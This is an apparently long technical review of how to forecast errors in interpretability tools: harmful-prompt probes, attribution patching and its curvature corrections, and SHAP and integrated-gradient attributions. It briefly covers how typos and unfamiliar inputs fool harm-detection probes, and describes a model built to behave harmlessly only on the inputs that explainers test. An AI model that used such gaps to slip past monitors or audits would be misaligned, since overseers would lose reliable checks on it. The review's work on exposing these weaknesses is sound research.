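A typical harmful training prompt scores 1 + 1 = 2, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 0.88. A harmless prompt from a new source, where the second entry tends to be larger, has the activation (−2, 0.8). Its score is −1 + 8 = 7, which gives a probability of 0.999. The probe wrongly classifies this prompt as harmful, with more confidence than it had on nearly all of its training examples.

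The formula doesn't compare the new activation with the training data. The score keeps growing as an input moves further along the probe's direction, and the probability approaches 1. Someone forecasting errors from distance to the threshold would rate the verdict on such an input among the least likely to be wrong.

Small changes to an input can also move its score across a wide margin. In David and colleagues' typo experiment, the median malicious prompt's score barely changed, but one in twenty fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt could therefore have scored 0.9 without typos and about 0.4 with them, so a score far from the threshold does not show that the verdict would survive small changes in wording.

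### Distance from the training activations

An analyst can check for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far an activation lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the different spread in each direction:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the training activations. In the example above, a second entry of 0.8 is eight times its usual deviation, so the distance is large even though 0.8 is small compared with the first entry.

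In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use such distances. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict when a language model's answers are unreliable. These probes forecast a model's failures, so the results also show what to expect from a method trained to predict a probe's mistakes from activations.

Their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the remaining answers improve as the user rejects the ones the forecast ranks as riskiest. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0 for random rejection. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets with short answers. From left to right, the training data generally become less similar to the test data.

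| Forecast | Same dataset | Mix of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on middle-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on Mahalanobis distances | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Probe on relative Mahalanobis distances | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

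The distance-based probes performed poorly, and did worse than random rejection when trained on one dataset from the same task. The ordinary probe did better in every column but also lost about half its value under the larger changes. The model's own probability needs no training data, so its score stayed the same throughout, and it beat every probe under the larger changes.

Stacey and colleagues found that, for long answers, no method did much better than chance on unfamiliar data by their main measure of correctness. The probes did somewhat better when a language model judged correctness.

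The choice of layer made little difference on the training source but a large difference on other sources. Averaged over two models, probes on the final layer scored 0.52 on the training source and 0.06 on other sources, while probes on a middle layer scored 0.58 and 0.27. An analyst who picks a layer by its results on the training source could easily choose a poor one.

Distance from the training data was more useful for deciding when to stop trusting a probe. Stacey and colleagues built a combined forecast that uses the ordinary probe near the training data and relies more on the model's own probability further away. For Llama's short answers, it scored 0.66 on the same dataset and 0.61 with a mix of other datasets, better than either part alone. Under the three larger changes, it scored 0.57, the same as the model's own probability.

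Those identical scores suggest that the distances mostly identified whole datasets as unfamiliar, and the method then ignored the probe on nearly all of their inputs. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't separate the probe's correct verdicts from its mistakes within a new dataset. The evidence that the method can make finer distinctions is inconsistent. With a mix of other datasets, the combination helped for Llama but scored slightly below the model's own probability for Gemma-2-9B. The method also ranks each input against the rest of the test set, so it would need changes before it could score inputs one at a time.

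### Gaussian process probes

An earlier paper, *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023), built uncertainty into the probe by replacing the single classifier with a probability distribution over many classifiers. Training examples rule out the classifiers that disagree with them. The remaining classifiers give similar answers on inputs like the training data, but can give very different ones on unfamiliar inputs.

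This separates two situations in which an ordinary probe would give a probability of 0.5. If similar training examples have conflicting labels, most of the remaining classifiers give a probability near 0.5, because the concept is unclear. If there are no similar examples, some classifiers give nearly 0 and others nearly 1, and only their average is 0.5. More labelled data would help in the second situation but not in the first.

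The uncertainty about an input a, before conversion to a probability, is

variance = k(a, a) − k(a, D) K⁻¹ k(D, a)

where k measures the similarity between two activations, D stands for the training examples, and K contains their similarities to one another. The second term is the uncertainty that the training examples remove. Suppose there is one training example with a reliable label, and its similarity to the new input is ρ, on a scale where identical directions have similarity 1. The remaining share of the variance is then 1 − ρ², which is 19% for a similarity of 0.9 and 99% for a similarity of 0.1. The labels don't appear in the formula, so an input's variance depends only on which examples the probe has had, and not on whether its verdicts were right.

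Wang, Ku and colleagues compared a Gaussian process probe with a set of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the same examples. They used pictures of coloured shapes and deliberately randomised the labels for some concepts. When half of the positive labels were wrong, the correct probability was 0.5, but the linear probes often gave similar values near 0 or 1. The Gaussian process gave values around 0.5 once it had enough examples. Agreement between copies of a probe is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially when there are few training examples.

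The Gaussian process also detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best standard methods, including Mahalanobis distance. But these images were random noise, which is much easier to recognise than a harmful request in a new style. The tests covered only image models, so they don't show whether the method would catch a text harm detector's mistakes.

### Single verdicts and whole datasets

Some forecasts can identify a probe's individual mistakes, while others only predict how well it will do on a group of inputs.

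| Forecast | Level at which it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length, late typos, phrasing | Groups of inputs that an analyst can recognise one at a time | Gives a group's risk, and changes with the probe's design |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | Whole dataset | Needs labels from the new source |
| Test set with a reason to lie | Whole dataset | A result on one kind of lie may not carry over to another |
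| Ratings of principal components | Whole dataset | Predicts which directions transfer, not the error rate |
| Distance from the threshold | Single verdicts on familiar data | Can be most confident on the strangest inputs |
| Distance from training activations | Mostly whole datasets | Poor at ranking mistakes within a new source |
| Gaussian process variance | Single inputs | Tested only on images, with random noise as the unfamiliar data |

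The per-input methods all miss confident mistakes on prompts close to the training data. A harmless question about killing a Python process may resemble the harmful training prompts in both wording and activation. The probe's score is then far above the threshold and the activation is close to the training examples, so both distances suggest that the verdict is reliable. An analyst who knows about trigger words can still flag the prompt by its vocabulary, and labelling a sample of such prompts would show how often the probe gets them wrong.

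## Attribution patching: forecasting the error of a gradient estimate

One patched run is enough to measure the error of an attribution-patching estimate, so forecasting that error is useful only if it takes less computation than the run. The patched result is the reference measurement here, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines its limits.

### The curvature that the estimate leaves out

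As before, M is the output measure and δ is the change that a patch makes to the activation a. Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function from its derivatives at one point, gives the difference between the true effect, M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate, ∇M · δ:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. The number δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope of M changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder depends on how the second derivatives change, and it shrinks faster than the first term as the patch gets smaller.

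Zhang and Wang compare the first term with the estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

A score of 0.1 means the predicted error is about 10% of the estimate, while a score near 1 means it is as large as the estimate, so even the sign may be wrong.

Suppose M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), an output that rises quickly and then levels off, and the patch moves a from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1, while the true effect is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. The second derivative at 0 is −1, which gives a score of 0.5. This somewhat overstates the actual error, which is 37% of the estimate. Adding the second-order term, −½, gives a corrected estimate of 0.5. This is too low, but its error of 0.132 is about a third of the original 0.368.

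Zhang and Wang also prove limits on how far the score can be from the actual relative error:

(1 − α) R ≤ |error| / |estimate| ≤ (1 + α) R, with α = L‖δ‖³ / (3 |δᵀHδ|)

L is the fastest rate at which the second derivatives change along the patch, and the limits apply when α is below 1. In the example, L is 1 and α is 1/3, so the relative error must lie between 0.33 and 0.67.

Nobody knows L in advance for a real network, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from second derivatives at three points along each patch. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss where the gradient changes fastest, so the bound is only a rough guide.

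Calculating the score requires Hδ but not the whole matrix H, which would have nearly 17 million entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers. A first backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and δ is a single number, and a second backward pass differentiates that number with respect to the activation to give Hδ. Zhang and Wang estimate that the whole calculation takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass, and they measured 2.8 to 2.9 times in practice.

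### Large patches need several steps

The correction becomes more accurate if the analyst splits the patch into smaller steps and recalculates the derivatives at each one. In the example, the first half-step, from 0 to 0.5, adds 0.375. At 0.5 the slope has fallen to 0.607, so the second half-step adds 0.227. The total is 0.602, which reduces the error from 0.132 to 0.030. In general, using K steps divides the upper bound on the remaining error by K².

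A one-step correction can make the estimate for a large patch worse. If the patch moves a from 0 to 3, the true effect is 0.950 and the original estimate is 3. The one-step correction subtracts 4.5 and gives −1.5, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. Using three steps gives an estimate of 0.752.

Another option is to take the slope halfway along the patch, which cancels the quadratic term. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) does this in its theoretical analysis. For the patch from 0 to 1, it gives 0.607, slightly better than two half-steps. But each component needs a separate run with that component set to its halfway point, and a patched run of the same length would give the exact answer.

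### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included completing facts and naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

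| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On the recipient task, five steps cut the error by 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Pythia-410M, the patch was too large for one step, and the correction more than doubled the error. On factual completion, where attribution patching was least accurate, no version of the correction helped much.

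Curvature may not be the main cause of those remaining errors. As the steps get smaller, their sum should approach the patched result. Yet for Gemma's facts, integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along the patch, left an error of 40.6% with ten steps, almost the same as the five-step correction left. On Pythia's recipient task, it still left 18.5% with 35 steps. When two such methods level off at about the same error, the likely explanations include rounding or a mismatch between the path they follow and the patched run, and the score can't detect errors of that kind.

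### Where the curvature comes from

An MLP neuron (a unit in the layers between a model's attention layers) applies a curved function f to its input z. Forecasting the error from the curvature of f would take almost no computation, but Zhang and Wang's results suggest the forecast would be poor. They found a correlation of only 0.04 between the curvature of f and the curvature of the model's output with respect to z. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and a correction based on f alone left errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network.

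For MLP neurons, I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. If h = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh) f″(z) + (d²M/dh²) f′(z)²

The first term multiplies the neuron's own curvature by dM/dh, the neuron's influence on the model's output. That influence varies widely between neurons and can be positive or negative, so a comparison that leaves it out can show no correlation even when f causes most of the error.

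Another of their results suggests that a neuron's activation function f often causes much of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches to a neuron's input but only 4% for patches to its output, which comes after f. An analyst who patches neuron outputs can therefore avoid much of the error without forecasting it.

The conclusion is more convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, after its attention calculation, so any curvature must come from later in the network. For these heads, the one-step correction reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M.

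### Screening, flagging and correcting

Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every component's effect with attribution patching, then correcting only those with a high reliability score. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect on the recipient task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher listing the 20 most important heads would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 clearly indicated that the estimate could be wrong. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

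Across 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error. Its AUROC for detecting errors above 50% was 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of those errors, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had such an error.

These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had large errors, compared with 3% of those below the threshold. The score identifies acceptable estimates quite well, but it is worse at ranking the flagged ones. Given the other figures, the AUROC could be as low as 0.70 only if a higher score among flagged estimates did not mean a higher risk.

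Small effects seem to cause much of the difficulty, since a tiny absolute error can be a large relative one. Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of the patch and, separately, by true effect. In both cases, the AUROC was above 0.97 in each of the upper three quarters.

If the analyst corrects only components with scores of at least τ, the error in the sum of the effects, apart from the remainders, is at most τ times the sum of the absolute values of the uncorrected estimates. For example, if τ is 0.3 and those absolute values add up to 10, this part of the error is at most 3.

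### The cost of the score

On GPT-2's recipient task, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. But computing a component's score already gives its one-step correction, because both use δᵀHδ. Selecting components by score therefore saves computation only if the next step requires more of it, such as a five-step correction or a patched run.

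The score also has to compete with patching the component directly. Calculated separately for each component, it takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas a patched run takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a way to share the work, which is to include every component's change in δ and calculate Hδ once for all of them. For component i, this gives

δᵢHᵢ₁δ₁ + δᵢHᵢ₂δ₂ + … + δᵢHᵢₙδₙ

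Only the term δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ applies to patching component i alone. The other terms describe interactions with components that this patch would leave unchanged. For example, suppose M = a₁a₂, both activations are 0, and patching would raise each to 1. Raising either one alone doesn't change M, but the shared calculation gives each a correction of ½.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that such interactions can be very large. In Qwen3-8B on the recipient task, the median ratio of the combined size of a head's interaction terms to the head's own curvature was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. An analyst therefore has to choose between separate calculations, which take longer than patching, and a shared one that may mostly reflect interactions.

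### Specific causes of missed effects

AtP*, an earlier remedy, is designed to avoid this trade-off by targeting known causes of error. In the AtP* paper (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching gives a low estimate to an important component.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head divides its weight among tokens according to their scores, and once one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely change the weights. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 5, so the first gets a weight of 0.993. A patch that makes the scores equal reduces this to 0.5, a fall of 0.493. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.033. The reliability score is about 2.5, which flags the estimate, but the one-step correction still gives only 0.115.

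AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. Doing this for all the heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second situation is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total falls to 0.1. To prevent this, AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. In one test on Pythia-12B, two badly underestimated neurons had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would produce, but a third had no direct effect.

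Kramár and colleagues also describe a check for important components that the screening missed. The analyst sets aside the components with the largest estimates, patches random groups of the rest, and compares the groups that include each component with those that don't. This gives an upper confidence limit on the largest missed effect. The check assumes that the effects of components in a group roughly add up, so strong interactions can make it unreliable.

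Their experiments measured how well AtP* ranks components rather than how accurately it estimates their effects. Zhang and Wang measured the error in the estimated effect sizes, using their own implementation of AtP* on Pythia-410M. AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neuron inputs. With the one-step curvature correction, the errors were 1.0% and 11.7%.

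Kramár and colleagues expect attribution patching to be more accurate for small components, such as single heads or neurons, than for whole layers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that it failed on the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the patched results over 100 pairs of prompts. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards by fixed rules, raised the correlation to 0.956 with about the same amount of computation.

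Attribution patching can also be very inaccurate in a new kind of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimates and patched results in π0.5, a robot-control model (r = 0.089). Of all the types of change tested, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instructions, but the patched effect was negative. Patching a small sample of runs would reveal failures this severe before anyone relied on the estimates.

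A small gradient can be correct. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) studies heads that divide their attention between tokens carrying the same information. Lowering one token's score shifts attention to the others, so the output barely changes. The gradient and a patch to that one score both correctly show almost no effect, although changing the scores together could have a large one. The paper's method estimates these joint effects. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than ordinary attribution patching for single heads on 12 of 13 tasks, as expected of a method designed to estimate joint effects.

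### Learning the error from a few patched runs

Zhang, Zheng and Wang use a small number of patched runs instead of second derivatives. Each run gives a component's true effect and the error of its estimate. If unpatched components have similar errors, one run can improve their estimates too.

In GPT-2, for example, four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts. The components with the largest errors on one set of prompts also tended to have the largest errors on another, and the errors tended to have the same sign.

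For a single prompt, the method makes 256 patched runs per layer, and each layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. The method first patches 64 neurons spread evenly over the range of estimated effects and adds the median error of their estimates to every estimate it has not checked. It uses the other 192 runs to check the largest estimates.

Using the median error as the correction limits the influence of a few extreme errors. Suppose five estimates have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, for a total absolute error of 5.8. Shifting every estimate by the median, 0.2, reduces the total to 5.0. Shifting by the mean, 1.16, raises it to about 7.7, because four of the five estimates become less accurate.

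On Gemma-2-9B, this method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. On two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 11% to 24%. The gains fell to between 4% and 23% when Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against a reference with more precise arithmetic, so rounding accounted for part of the improvement.

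The 64 neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift raised the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on Gemma's recipient task. Neurons with large estimates can have errors that differ in size or sign from those of ordinary neurons.

One shift doesn't always work well, because sometimes too few of the errors have the same sign. In Gemma, at least three quarters of the neurons had errors of the same sign in only about half of the prompt–layer combinations. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the correction mainly improves estimates of smaller effects.

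The next table compares methods on Gemma's recipient task. The error is the sum of all the neurons' absolute errors, as a percentage of the sum of their absolute true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP*, then patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
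| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Median correction and patching | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five steps took longer than patching all 14,336, so separate curvature corrections are a poor choice for neurons, at least with this hardware and software. The original estimates were already accurate here, so the comparison is weaker evidence about settings where attribution patching has errors of 20% or 50%.

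### Errors that recur across prompts

An analyst who studies many prompts of the same kind can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,600 patched runs on calibration prompts for each model and task. When they split those prompts in half, the heads' errors in the two halves correlated at 0.57 to 0.81, so much of the error was systematic.

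An analyst can use the learned errors to choose which heads to patch, or to correct a head's estimate without patching it. The first use requires the expected size of the error that remains after any correction, and the second also requires the error's sign. Suppose head A's estimate is too low by 2 on every prompt, while head B's is too low by 5 on half of the prompts and too high by 5 on the other half. Adding 2 to head A's estimate removes its error. No constant correction helps head B, because its average error is zero, but patching it removes an error of 5 on every prompt.

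Zhang and colleagues prove that adding a correction c to the estimate of a head's average effect over many prompts reduces the average error e exactly when c has the same sign as e and is less than twice as large. With an error of 2, a correction of 3 leaves an error of −1, while corrections of 5 and −1 both leave an error of size 3.

On factual completion, the learned corrections reduced the error of these averages by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no patched runs on the test prompts. The calibration runs covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Estimating the average effects directly from the same runs gave 6 to 15 times as much error across the tasks, because a head's effect varied more between prompts than the error of its estimate did.

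The same procedure raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the recipient task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they calibrated by patching heads on the prompts where the estimates were largest. Suppose a head's estimate is too low by 1 on the tenth of prompts with large estimates and too high by 0.2 on the rest, so that on average it is too high by 0.08. Calibrating on the large estimates would add 1 to every estimate, leaving the average too high by 1.08. Patching each head on randomly chosen prompts avoids this bias, though it uses more runs on heads that hardly matter.

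Learning which heads to patch also gave mixed results. With 16 patched runs per prompt, the learned choice reduced the error on Qwen3-8B's recipient task by 12% compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates, using the same total compute. On factual completion, it raised the error by 20% because the heads with the largest estimates already included most of those with the largest errors.

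Curvature can help the analyst choose heads. Zhang and colleagues gave every head's change a random sign before calculating Hδ, and repeated this with different signs. On average, the interactions between heads cancel, leaving each head's own curvature. With 128 patched runs per prompt, choosing heads this way reduced the error on factual completion by 31% to 35%. The analyst makes these calculations only on calibration prompts, so the computation is spread over all later prompts.

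Both methods save time only in long analyses. Zhang and colleagues project that the corrections to averages will save more time than they take after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, and the learned choice of heads after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts with 16 runs each. In shorter analyses, it is better to use the time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

The calibration and test prompts also came from the same tasks, so the results don't show whether a head's error on one task predicts its error on another. Before using learned corrections on new prompts, an analyst can patch a small random sample of heads and prompts and compare the errors with and without the corrections. If the corrections don't reduce the error, the uncorrected estimates are safer.

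## Input attributions: when the scores given to words or pixels mislead

Checking a score for a word or pixel is harder than checking an attribution-patching estimate, because there is more than one reasonable way to remove a word or pixel and measure the effect. Sarpong and Commey trace most known failures to choices built into each method:

| Choice | Typical failure | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
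| Using only the gradient at the input | Important features score near zero | Gradient maps |
| Baseline | Scores change size or sign with the baseline | Integrated gradients |
| How to remove features | Scores reflect behaviour on unrealistic inputs | SHAP, LIME, occlusion |
| Random sampling | Scores differ between runs | LIME, sampled SHAP |
| Altered rules for the backward pass | The map hardly depends on the network's weights | Guided backpropagation |

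SHAP estimates Shapley values, LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input, and occlusion covers one part of the input at a time. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the backward pass. An analyst can test for the last two failures by repeating the run with a new random seed or by randomising the network's weights, and can look for signs of the other three on individual inputs.

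### Saturation

Suppose f(x) = min(x, 1), the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the distance from the baseline to the input, 2, by the average slope between them. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

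A zero gradient next to a large output change is therefore a warning, and it takes only two forward passes and one backward pass to find. With several features, the analyst can compare the total change with the total that the gradients predict:

gap = f(x) − f(x′) − Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, the gap is 1 and comes from curvature, as does the error of attribution patching. The same check works for integrated gradients, whose scores don't add up to the output change if the calculation uses too few steps.

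Scores can add up to the change in output and still be wrong, because errors can cancel. Suppose f = min(x₁, 1) + max(x₂ − 1, 0), with both inputs at 2 and both baselines at 0. Each feature adds 1 to the output, but multiplying each gradient by the input's change from its baseline gives scores of 0 and 2. Both scores are wrong, although their total is correct.

In deep networks, the gradient can also change erratically between nearly identical inputs. VarGrad, one of the methods that Sarpong and Commey survey, measures how much each feature's gradient varies when the analyst adds a little noise to the input. A large variance suggests that a score from a single gradient is unreliable.

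### Baselines

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. If an image classifier recognises a black cat and the baseline is a black image, the cat's fully black pixels score zero. An analyst can predict this failure before computing any scores by listing the features close to their baseline values.

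Other effects of the baseline are harder to foresee. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that, for the same model and input, switching from an all-zero baseline to an average one can flip the sign of most features' scores. A simple check is to compute the scores with several reasonable baselines and flag the features whose sign or rank changes.

Some methods average the scores over many baselines, which can hide how much a feature's score depends on the baseline. A feature that scores +3 with half the baselines and −3 with the other half averages zero, just like a feature that never matters.

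Sarpong and Commey consider baseline dependence a failure only if the analyst doesn't report the baseline or presents the scores as independent of it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data. One model computes x₁ and another computes 11x₁ − 10x₂, so they make the same prediction on every realistic input. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), SHAP in its usual form gives scores of 1 and 0 for the first model, and 11 and −10 for the second. The scores differ because SHAP also runs the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

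The second model outputs 11 and −10 on those two inputs. If its outputs on realistic inputs lie between 0 and 1, these values are a clear warning. An analyst can also check whether the altered inputs produce activations far from those of the training data.

Another version of SHAP replaces a removed feature with values that are realistic given the remaining features. If the average prediction is 0, this version gives both features a score of ½ in both models, even though the first model ignores x₂. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which version to use. The usual version is better for finding which features the model's formula uses, and the other is better for finding which features carry information about its prediction.

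Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a dishonest developer's model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the unrealistic, altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use. The model's outputs on those inputs look normal, so the analyst has to check whether the inputs are realistic.

Removing a feature and rerunning the model is an obvious way to check the feature's score, but the output may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. One remedy is to retrain the model on data without the features that a method ranks highest, but this evaluates the method on a whole dataset and can't check a single explanation.

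Training can make removal more realistic. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model that their company, Guide Labs, trained to fill in randomly masked tokens. Its training inputs therefore already contained masked words, and it learned to predict from whatever tokens remained. Scores computed by masking its input should therefore resemble those of the second version of SHAP, which can give credit to words that the model ignores when it has the full text.

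### Spending more computation on doubtful explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues predict a fast Shapley explainer's errors and use the predictions to decide which explanations to improve. On one negative restaurant review, the explainer gave credit to the words "Better than" but missed "not amazing", which was highlighted in the reference explanation.

For text, a small neural network predicts the explainer's squared error from the average of the text's token embeddings. On a dataset of census records, accepting only the half of the records with the lowest predicted error reduced the mean squared error from 0.014 to 0.003.

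For text, the more expensive explanation adds the tokens in 12 random orders and averages their effects. This takes 1,201 runs for a text of 100 tokens and can still be less accurate than the fast explainer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore combine the two:

combined scores = λ × fast scores + (1 − λ) × sampled scores

They choose λ separately for groups of inputs with similar forecast risk. Suppose the mean squared error is 4 for the fast scores and 12 for the sampled scores, and the errors are unrelated. The best λ is then 12/(4 + 12) = 0.75, and the combined error is 0.75² × 4 + 0.25² × 12 = 3, lower than either alone.

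On the news articles and the toxicity texts, replacing the fast scores with sampled ones increased the error, while combining the two reduced it. With extra computation on only 20% of the restaurant and business reviews, the worst 4% of explanations agreed with the reference better than the worst 10% had before.

The forecast predicts how far an explanation is from the Shapley values, so it can't detect flaws in the Shapley values themselves. In the example with two equal features, a fast explainer that returned 11 and −10 would have no error by this measure.

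### Explaining a class the model did not choose

When a model misclassifies an image, an analyst may ask why it chose the wrong class or what evidence it found for the right one. Results in *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that attributions are less reliable for the second question.

Each image was divided into 50 regions, which each method ranked by importance for a given class. The regions were then revealed in that order, and the model's probability for the class was averaged along the way. A high average means that revealing the top-ranked regions quickly restores that probability.

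These averages are lower for a class that the model rejects, even with a perfect ranking. A fairer comparison is with greedy search, which tries every remaining region at each step and adds the best one. The table gives each method's average as a percentage of greedy search's, calculated from the results for the image classifier CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Method | Correct images, chosen class | Misclassified images, chosen class | Misclassified images, true class |
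|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 53% | 38% | 21% |
| HSIC (statistical dependence on random masks) | 82% | 59% | 30% |
| RISE (weighted average of random masks) | 77% | 60% | 41% |
| PhaseWin (faster version of greedy search) | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The last two columns use the same 2,000 images, so differences between images can't explain the fall. Two other classifiers showed the same pattern. Gu and colleagues suggest that weak responses to the true class make gradient maps and random masks less reliable. Checking whether the explained class is the model's first choice is therefore useful for forecasting failures, and it takes no extra computation.

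Greedy search is an imperfect standard because it optimises a measure closely related to the one used to score it. The model misclassified the full images, but the partial images from greedy search gave the true class an average probability of 0.74 at their best point. This may be partly because the model responds unusually to partly hidden images.

### SHAP scores for SAE latents

Attribution methods can also score SAE latents instead of words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such scores with the effects of changing the latents. They trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from an SAE's latents in GPT-2 small. They used SHAP and two gradient methods to score each latent's contribution to the probe's output, then increased each of 116 latents and measured the change in the language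 model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

SHAP scores had a rank correlation with the size of the effect of only 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. Their correlations with its direction were −0.05 for the probe and −0.16 for the network, neither distinguishable from zero. Of 15 tests across all methods, 6 remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which accounts for tests that look significant by chance. Three of those 6 are really one result, because they come from methods that are mathematically identical for a linear probe.

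The attribution methods agreed much better with one another for the neural-network probe (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods is weak evidence that their scores match measured effects.

However, SHAP was used to explain the probe, while the intervention measured the language model. If the probe relies on latents that the model doesn't use, SHAP scores that are accurate for the probe will still fail this test. The results are therefore strong evidence against using these scores as a guide to the model, but weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the probe.

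Two further results could help an analyst predict failures:

- Averaging scores over many sentences hides whether a latent is active on the current one. Switching off an inactive latent has no effect, so a high average score for it is misleading on that sentence.
- When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment, the scores identified the latents that changed with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. Scores are therefore a poor guide to the effect of something missing from the text.

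### What the scores alone cannot reveal

A positive score doesn't reliably show that increasing a feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing, even when the method makes no numerical errors.

The models max(x − 1, 0), min(x, 1) and min(x, 3 − x) all output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2. Any complete method, one whose scores add up to the change in output, must therefore give x a score of 1 in each model. Yet when x rises slightly above 2, the first model's output rises, the second's stays the same and the third's falls.

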